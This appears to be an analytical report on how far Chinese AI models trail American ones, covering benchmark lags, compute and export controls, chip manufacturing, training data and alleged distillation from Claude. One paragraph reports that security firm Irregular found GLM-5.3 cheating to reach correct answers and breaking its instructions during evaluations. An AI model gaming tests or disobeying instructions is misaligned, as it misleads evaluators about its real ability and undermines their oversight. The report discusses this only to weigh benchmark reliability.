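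Test conditions also affect scores. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. For the capability tests, CAISI also switched off some of the safeguards that make American models refuse certain requests. That is the right way to measure capability, but ordinary customers use the models with the safeguards on, so the gap they experience in cybersecurity may be smaller.

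None of these lags accounts for cost. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini as the American model closest to DeepSeek V4 Pro in ability and price, then compared the cost of tasks that both solved. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. DeepSeek charged less than OpenAI for each token its model wrote but more than twice as much for each new token it read, and models need different numbers of tokens for the same task.

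A cheaper model could make up for lower ability by trying a problem several times, at least where someone can check the answers. CAISI limited tokens rather than spending on long tasks, so cheaper models got no extra attempts. That suits a comparison of ability, but a company with a fixed budget might find the gap smaller. Mozilla calculated that on September 1, 2026, the best open model was three points behind the leading closed model on the Intelligence Index, at 60% of the price.

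### Open-weight is not the same as Chinese

Many of these estimates measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, but people quote them as estimates of China's lag. As long as the best open-weight model is Chinese, such an estimate is an upper limit on China's lag on the same test. The actual lag could be smaller if a Chinese company had a better closed model. If an American model such as Amazon's Ergo became the best open-weight model, a small gap would show only that the US was releasing good open-weight models.

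Dating Chinese models by the release of their weights can also make China look further behind than it is. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, customers could already use it through a coding subscription, but the company planned to wait two weeks before publishing the weights, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. Counting from the publication of the weights would add those two weeks to the lag.

### The case that the true lag is longer

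Public comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. As Raschka points out, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic, for example, gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations in April 2026. CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code into a working attack. Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. A comparison limited to models on general sale would have shown an American lead of 20 percentage points on this test instead of 36.

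Both American and Chinese companies have unreleased models, so the lag between their best internal models matches the public lag only if both sides hold their models back equally long. If American labs typically waited four months and Chinese labs one, the internal lag would be three months longer than the public one. Outsiders have no good data on these delays. A longer internal lag is more likely than a shorter one, though, because safety concerns give American labs a reason to delay their most capable models, and Chinese labs that want users and attention have a reason to release early.

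Another argument is that indexes hide weaknesses on the hardest tasks. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious result an attacker can achieve. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so an average of 20 times. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the results fit the British institute's earlier estimate of a lag of four to seven months. A model only a few months behind can therefore fail to complete any of the attacks, even when the best models complete about half.

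Another Chinese model soon overcame that weakness. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000. The result is not directly comparable with Kimi K3's because Firefox and Chrome are different targets, but GLM-5.3 could clearly do serious work of a kind that Kimi K3 had failed at three months earlier.

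High scores can also come from cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular in which the model carried out multi-stage attacks. In separate evaluations, it broke its instructions. Answers reached by cheating count as successes unless the evaluator checks how the model got them. Correcting for this would lengthen the measured lag only if Chinese models cheated more often than American ones or evaluators caught them less often, and one firm's tests of one model cannot establish either.

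The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues instead that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. If Chinese labs depend on distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of others, they may be able to follow closely but not lead. Their lag would then be a poor measure of how well they would do on their own. The resulting models are still just as capable for users and for robot makers who want to build on them.

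### The case that the true lag is shorter

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, sees a smaller gap between the two countries. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* reports that Kimi K3 came second on an index from the testing company Vals AI, third on the Intelligence Index and first in a web page building contest. Moonshot achieved this with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI, and Lambert thinks distillation could have contributed only a little. GLM-5.3 appeared a few weeks later with about 750 billion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, and Lambert judged it roughly at the frontier on coding-agent benchmarks.

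Rankings like these are weaker evidence than measured lags, since a model can come third and still be well behind the first two. GLM-5.3's coding scores also date from the day of its announcement, before outsiders could download the weights. Epoch AI later found a six- to seven-month lag in cybersecurity, which suggests a model can be near the front in one kind of work and much further back in another. Coding agents are a large market, so it would make sense for Z.ai to concentrate on them.

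Mozilla's figures give a stronger reason to expect the gap to close. The length of task that open models can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, it would grow more than eightfold in a year for open models and about four and a half times for closed ones, enough to close the gap. But a doubling time depends heavily on when the first and last models in the data came out. Mozilla also writes that the gap "resets every release cycle", because each new closed model opens it again.

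For many users the remaining gap may not matter. According to Mozilla, either an open or a closed model will do for tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and most requests to an AI model are far shorter. Lambert agrees that open models become very attractive once they can do a given job, because they are much cheaper. But Interconnects also argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed labs could pull further ahead by learning from their customers. They can see how millions of people respond to their models and may be able to train on that feedback continuously, while a lab that gives its weights away sees little of how people use them.

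## How large is the computing gap, and how does it slow model development?

The United States has roughly seven to 14 times as much AI computing power as China, depending on what analysts count. Export controls contribute to this gap by limiting the chips that Chinese companies can buy and the chips that China can make. Chinese models nevertheless trail by months rather than years. A chip shortage hinders a model's final training less than it hinders the earlier experiments and the work of running the finished model for users.

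### Chips, money and data centers

Chips differ greatly in speed, so Epoch AI expresses each stock of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, which first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures theoretical peak speed and ignores software, which is a weakness of Chinese chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit but cautions against relying on operations per second alone.

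Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and their share had been falling. Google alone owned about 25%, or around five million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together at 71%, about 14 times the Chinese share. These estimates come from company accounts, analysts' reports and media coverage of large purchases. For uncertain numbers, Epoch AI repeats the calculation with many plausible values and reports the median and a range.

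The 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips, which may be a large part of China's stock. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number in two ways. One method counts chips that indictments and press reports say went missing outside China, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers inside China by the number of chips each seems to sell. The methods give about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows whether investigators catch a tenth of the smuggling or most of it.

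The middle estimate is about 3% of the world's stock. Adding it would raise China's share to roughly 8% and cut the American lead to about nine to one. Epoch AI reaches a similar result using customs data. It estimates that 72% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself.

| Measure | US | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
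| Ownership, end of 2025 | 71% of world total (five companies) | 5% | 14 |
| Ownership, with smuggled chips | 71% | 8% | 9 |
| Location of chips since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 7 |
| 2026 output of the leading chip designer | Nvidia, 23 million H100-equivalents | Huawei, 880,000 | 26 |
| One large data center | Colossus 2, about 1.2 million | Horinger, 81,000 | 14 |

The comparison of Nvidia with Huawei shows what the two companies supply, not what each country has, since Nvidia sells worldwide and other Chinese companies also design AI chips.

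Comparing individual labs would be more useful than comparing national totals, but Epoch AI offers estimates only for American labs, and none for Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. China's entire stock, including smuggled chips, was about two million, so OpenAI alone may have had nearly as much computing power as all of China's companies owned, although the ranges around both figures are wide.

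American AI firms also spend far more on computing than Chinese ones. OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on it in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have less to spend. Processor supply can also limit spending. Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, said that it held down the company's capital spending in 2025.

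Analysts can check some of this with satellite images. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI used the images to see when each building's cooling fans started turning, estimated the electrical power from the cooling equipment, and calculated how many Huawei chips that power could run. The site has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A Google site reached 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, two years before Horinger. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest site has since doubled every seven months. China may have larger sites than Horinger, so this comparison is less reliable than the national totals.

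### Why China cannot simply make more chips

In October 2022 the US restricted exports of all advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply, but in April 2025 the US required licenses for that too. The US lifted the H20 restrictions in July, but China restricted imports of the chip. The US loosened its policy again in January 2026, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists strict conditions, including American testing of the chips and proof that US customers have enough.

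China therefore has a strong reason to make its own chips, and Huawei is its leading designer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are also much slower on average, their combined computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the favorable end of the uncertainty range. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent in computing power to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice Huawei's estimated output for the whole year.

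Export controls keep the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon out of China, so SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines. This is slower and more expensive. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the process that the Taiwanese company TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

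Huawei could compensate by making larger chips, but larger chips fail more often. If defects fall randomly on a silicon wafer, the share of good chips is roughly

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. Suppose there are 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a figure chosen only for illustration. About 26% of chips with an area of 665 square millimetres would work, compared with 45% of those with an area of 400. These are the approximate sizes of the pieces of silicon in Huawei's 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, and in its 2026 model, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them for this reason. The Ascend 950 has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, which puts it about four years behind.

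Memory is an even tighter limit for now. An AI chip can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, so the best ones sit next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before US controls on HBM took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026, while Chinese memory makers are only beginning to produce HBM in volume. The shortage is visible in Epoch AI's estimate of what Huawei will make in 2026:

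| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only about one chip in six has Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

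More memory alone would not solve the problem. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and its chips pair each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power. Together, these give Nvidia's output nearly 200 times the computing power of what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM. By 2028 Nvidia's lead in memory should shrink to 11 times, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte should grow to nine times as its chips improve, leaving a total gap of about 100 times. These forecasts depend on both companies' plans, and some of Nvidia's have already slipped.

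Software widens the gap. Developers run Nvidia's chips with a mature set of programs called CUDA, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia.

Huawei is most competitive when it connects many chips. Its newest system links up to 8,192, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. The figures are not directly comparable, because any two chips in the Nvidia rack can exchange data at full speed, while distant chips in Huawei's system share links that may become congested. Good software could reduce congestion by keeping the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Chinese labs that use the system will also find faults in it, which should help Huawei fix them.

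Some Chinese companies already train on domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, best known for food delivery, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If that is true, Chinese hardware can handle a large training run, but it is not clear from the claim how much longer the run took than it would have on Nvidia's chips.

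### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese lab can use chips without owning them or bringing them into China by renting them over the internet from a data center in, for example, Malaysia. Until November 2026 US rules generally allowed this, even for chips that the lab could not legally import. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese customers rent. Every total in the first table leaves this rented power out of China's share, and so understates how much computing power Chinese labs can use.

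The US moved to close this route with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers.

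"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second and so scores about 15,800. The limit is then:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

This is tiny by the standards of a leading lab. If the chips averaged 20% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need about seven years to do the 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates were used to train GPT-5. The limit covers linked data centers as well as single ones, so a lab cannot get around it by combining many small sites. The lab could still rent small, separate clusters for experiments.

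Under the rule, data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. BIS may grant some licenses, and it is taking public comments until January 19. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about whether earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, a summary of the same reporting, Faisal (2026) adds that Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prioritizes overseas providers.

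The lag keeps growing between releases, so a longer interval between them would increase it even if each new model started only two months behind, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. With six months between releases, the lag would rise from two months to eight and average five. With 12 months, it would rise to 14 and average eight. China's overall lag would grow less if other labs released strong models in between, but many of them face the same restrictions.

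Z.ai's experience is weaker evidence of the rule's effect. Its next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed a planned November release, reportedly in part because of American labs' safeguards against distillation. The new restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that it says can match others with two to three trillion because of a new design.

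### Final runs, experiments and users

Labs use computing power to run experiments that test which methods and data work best, to carry out the final training run that produces the model they release, and to serve that model to users. The final run takes only a small part of the total, though people who discuss the computing gap often have it in mind.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other labs. A final run needs little of a large lab's computing power, which leaves much of it for other work. By a rough calculation, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, running at 20% of peak speed, could do the operations estimated for GPT-5 in a little over a day,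 although no lab would devote its whole fleet to one run.

The same calculation for Horinger gives about 24 days. That assumes its buildings could work together as one system and Huawei's software could keep them running, neither of which is certain. Even so, China has enough chips on paper for final training runs of this size. It has far fewer to spare for the failed attempts, small tests and repeated trials from which a lab learns how to make the final run succeed.

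The shortage of computing power for experiments therefore probably hurts Chinese labs' chances of catching up the most. A lab that can test ten ideas at once will usually find a good one sooner than a lab that can test only one. A lab with few chips can copy published methods, but it will be slower to discover its own.

Developers use the same chips to serve users and to do research. When a model becomes popular, its developer has to limit the service, rent more chips or take some away from research. Limiting the service reduces the revenue that would have paid for more computing power, so a shortage of chips for serving users can leave research short of chips a few months later.

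Chinese chips can help first with serving, which means running finished models for users. A model writing an answer has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, Nvidia's chip offers 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar but about the same memory speed per dollar. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have begun to serve popular models but are only starting to be useful in training. Each Nvidia chip that a Huawei chip replaces in serving becomes available for research. But replacement has been slow, and SemiAnalysis' earlier *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that DeepSeek's models still produced most of their output on Western hardware.

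### Converting a compute deficit into months

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. A lab with a sixth of the leader's computing power could therefore match the leader's present model in a year, provided that it knew the same methods by then. For other deficits, the delay is

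months = 12 × log(deficit) / log(6)

A tenfold computing deficit gives a lag of about 15 months. By the same formula, the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI found for Chinese models since 2023 corresponds to a deficit of 6^(7/12), or about 2.8 times. China's total computing power is much further behind than that.

Part of the mismatch comes from an assumption in the formula, which is that the follower's computing power stays the same while it waits for better algorithms. In practice it grows too. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the budgets for training in both countries grew at that rate, a follower's effective resources would grow 6 × 2.5, or 15 times a year, and it would reach the leader's old level sooner:

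| Compute deficit | Lag with fixed budgets | Lag with budgets growing 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 3 months |
| 2.8 times | 7 months | 5 months |
| 7 times | 13 months | 9 months |
| 10 times | 15 months | 10 months |
| 14 times | 18 months | 12 months |
| 26 times | 22 months | 14 months |

If budgets are growing, a sevenfold computing deficit leads to a lag of nine months, only slightly longer than the two to eight months that analysts measured for China's best models in 2026. The 14-fold deficit in chip ownership still implies a longer lag than most of those analysts found.

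The results also depend heavily on the sixfold estimate. If algorithms improved only threefold a year, a tenfold deficit with fixed budgets would mean a lag of 25 months instead of 15. Applying the formula to a single pair of models would also be a mistake. For example, GPT-5 used 14 times as much training compute as the updated Qwen3, which implies a lag of 18 months, but GPT-5's small lead in score was equivalent to only three or four months of recent progress.

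### Why the lag is shorter than the deficit suggests

The computing gap that matters most for model development is the one between the best labs, and it may be smaller than the gap between the countries. Google and Meta use much of their computing power to choose which ads and posts to show, and the large cloud companies rent theirs to all kinds of customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that much of the world's supply goes to users other than the leading labs. A national ratio of ten to one therefore need not be the ratio between Anthropic and Moonshot, though this does not prove that Chinese labs get a larger share of their country's chips than American labs get of theirs.

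A follower also avoids some of what American labs spend on failed experiments. Once a lab has shown that a method works, others can often reproduce it without repeating the whole search, especially if someone publishes the details. Distillation can save further effort.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' abilities in recent years. This helps explain how a lab with fewer chips can stay close. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

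This weakens the idea that only a country with enormous data centers can train a frontier model (at 20% of peak speed, Horinger could do 10²⁶ operations in 36 days). It also casts doubt on comparisons that use outside estimates of training compute, because an inflated estimate for an American model makes a Chinese lab look more efficient than it is.

Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That fits the rest of the account, because labs find better algorithms by running experiments, and some ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one. Computing power not counted in a model's training total may therefore have helped produce its methods. If American labs keep those methods secret, a Chinese lab has to find them itself with fewer chips, and its lag will be longer than the formula suggests.

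### Are export controls the cause?

Chinese companies' efforts to get around the controls are the best evidence that the controls matter. Buyers have paid up to twice the normal price for smuggled Nvidia chips. DeepSeek lost time trying to train on Huawei's chips, and Moonshot expects to slow down if it loses its overseas supply. Companies would hardly accept these prices and delays if they could get what they needed at home. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory also directly limit Huawei in the areas where it is behind.

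Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that loosening export controls would help Chinese labs close the gap. It calculates that exports of three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so three million would be more than three times Huawei's estimated output for 2026. The controls can withhold that much computing power, although Chinese companies might not have bought that many chips, or Beijing might not have let them import them.

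Other evidence suggests that the controls are only part of the cause. Chinese AI companies earn much less than their American rivals and would probably have bought fewer chips even in an open market. Beijing's own restrictions on H20 imports also reduced supply. Epoch AI's seven-month average covers only the period since 2023, so it cannot show whether the lag changed after the controls began in October 2022. If computing power alone determined the lag, the lag should have grown as China's share of the world's chips fell, but the estimates for 2026 show no clear sign of that.

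*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report from the research firm Rhodium Group (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), rates a group of advanced economies it calls the G7+ as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing but on a par with China in AI models. The rating for models is generous to China, given the lags that others have measured. Still, the contrast suggests that an advantage in chips does not translate fully into an advantage in models.

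Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a 2025 claim from China that the country's chipmakers, led by Huawei, had largely overcome the American restrictions. Huawei has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells the chips, and DeepSeek's return to Nvidia is evidence against it. A more plausible argument is that the controls will eventually strengthen Chinese suppliers by giving them customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. Those customers could help Huawei improve its software quickly, but the company would still lack the machines to make denser chips.

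The controls have probably lengthened the lag, but nobody has measured well by how much. Their effect may become easier to see in 2027. By then Huawei should have used up its stockpile of foreign memory, and overseas data centers will need licenses to keep providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese labs.

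## Do Chinese labs lack good training data for language models?

Chinese labs seem to have enough ordinary text. Frontier models probably learn mostly from English text and computer code, which a lab in Beijing can collect about as easily as one in San Francisco. Chinese labs are more likely to lack material that is expensive to produce, such as experts' worked solutions. American labs and officials accuse them of filling that gap with answers taken from American models.

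### Web text

Estimates of how much of the web is in Chinese depend on the method of counting. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that 19% of all web pages are in Chinese and 20% in English. On the million most visited sites, Chinese falls to 2.8% and English rises to 22%. W3Techs (2026), which surveys websites rather than pages, found English on 49.2% of them in April 2025. Chinese was not among the top five languages, so its share was below 4.5%. An older count in Voronoi's *Visualizing the Most Used Languages on the Internet* puts Chinese at 1.4% of the top ten million websites.

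The low figures are probably the better guide to useful text, since popular sites tend to have more of it. But they leave out a lot of Chinese writing, because much of it is inside apps such as WeChat, which web crawlers cannot reach.

A shortage of Chinese text need not hold back a Chinese model. Mathematics and code are much the same everywhere, and a model that learns to reason in English can use much of that skill in Chinese. Developers in other countries already rely on this. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model whose planned training text was about three quarters English. Much English text is open to anyone. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes a huge archive of web pages and started a project in 2024 to correct the overrepresentation of English in it.

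A shortage of Chinese sources would mainly hurt a model's knowledge of subjects such as Chinese law or local history. American labs have the same problem, and the tests used for most estimates of China's lag barely cover those subjects.

Published training totals do not suggest that Chinese labs are short of data either. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion for its V3 model in 2024, and Moonshot reported 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2 in 2025. The American company Meta reported about 15 trillion for Llama 3 and up to 40 trillion for Llama 4. All of these models are now well behind the frontier, and a token count does not measure data quality, since a developer can raise it by adding poor pages or repeating good ones.

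Cursor, an American company that makes programming software, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which is some evidence that Moonshot's training data was good enough to build on. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor trained the model further on a large dataset of mostly code, and its prediction error on Cursor's own code fell steadily. This suggests that Moonshot's data had not taught the model everything useful about programming.

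Multimodal models also learn from images, video and sound, so it matters who owns the platforms where people post them. ByteDance owns the video app Douyin, and Google owns YouTube. Start-ups such as Moonshot and Anthropic have nothing similar. The owners do not disclose how much of this material they use for training, so it is unclear which country has the advantage.

### Licensed and expert-written material

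Books, journals and specially written solutions cost much more than web pages. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The total is about six times what MiniMax spent on all its research and development in 2025. The payment settled a legal claim, so it is not a market price for data, but few Chinese start-ups could afford that much. They might also never face such a claim, in which case copyright would be a heavier burden on American labs.

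Labs also pay programmers, doctors and other specialists to write hard problems and explain the answers. American labs can almost certainly spend more on this because they earn far more. But expert time is cheaper in China, so the gap in hours of work should be smaller than the gap in spending. Any figure for the gap in expert data would be a guess without a breakdown of what labs in both countries spend.

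### Conversations with users

A lab can learn from records of conversations what people want and where its model fails. Chinese labs have many users, but they see less of how people use models whose weights they release.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) suggests that Chinese labs have plenty of prompts but want better responses to train on. It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and the phone maker Xiaomi fed their own users' conversations into Claude and trained on its responses. Anthropic also suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model partly to attract foreign developers, whose coding sessions it could then feed into Claude for the same purpose.

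### Practice environments

In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and an automatic check rewards the successful attempts. An environment for programming might contain a faulty program, tools for editing it and hidden tests. The model tries many repairs, and training makes it more likely to repeat the steps that led to working ones. The model produces its own examples, so the scarce resource is well-designed tasks with reliable checks. If the tests are poor, training will reward tricks that pass them without fixing the program.

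These environments can be expensive. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. But AI can now help build them. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help develop its environments, and Z.ai used it to write tasks, solutions and tests. Z.ai's researchers also turned public records of software flaws into hacking puzzles.

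Running environments also takes computing power. A lab that has 10,000 tasks and wants 64 attempts at each must run 640,000 attempts, some of which may take hours. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a lab has too few environments or too few chips.

### Chinese policy

The Chinese government is trying to develop data as an industry. It set up a National Data Administration in 2023 and chose seven cities in 2024 as bases for data labeling, the work of sorting, marking and correcting examples. Guidelines published in January 2025 call for the labeling industry to grow by more than 20% a year through 2027. This should increase the supply of routine labels, but the hardest problems need specialists, whose numbers can't be increased quickly by setting a growth target.

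Censorship reduces the supply of training data. Under a 2024 security standard, developers must reject a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful under Chinese rules, which cover political material. The standard probably reduces Chinese models' knowledge of politics and history more than their skill in mathematics or code.

Beijing also encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that government documents promote the technique but contain no instruction for companies to use it on American models (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

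### How distillation works

Suppose a lab wants its model to get better at repairing software. It collects tasks, sends them to a stronger "teacher" model, and saves the teacher's answers, commands and, if possible, written reasoning. The lab then removes answers that fail a check and tidies the rest.

Next, the lab trains its own "student" model to predict the saved text one token at a time. For a task x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the training reduces

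loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. A lab can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Training a model on another model's answers doesn't always take much data. In a 2024 project that AsiaOne describes, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because the answer to one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

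The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the student how to reach an answer. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports an Anthropic experiment on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing software faults. A student that learned from Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4%, while one that learned from summaries of it scored 71.8%. This 8.6-point difference measures how much a distiller loses when the full reasoning is hidden, rather than how much distillation adds in total.

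Anthropic also found that gains in reasoning can spread to subjects that barely appear in the collected answers. But a student cannot learn what the teacher's answers do not reveal, such as the teacher's design and training methods. The student's developer still needs a good base model and enough chips to train it. The Shanghai researchers warned that labs relying too heavily on distillation could end up waiting for others to make breakthroughs.

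### The accusations and China's reply

Before 2026, around the release of DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its models' hidden reasoning, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, Anthropic told two US senators that actors linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026).

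Anthropic's September report gave much larger numbers. The daily averages here allow for the different periods it covered:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Alleged exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
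| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

An exchange does not necessarily produce a new training example. Anthropic says that Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. It also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and passed off the replies as their own models' work. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and used them for training. Anthropic competes with all these companies and took the figures from its own investigation.

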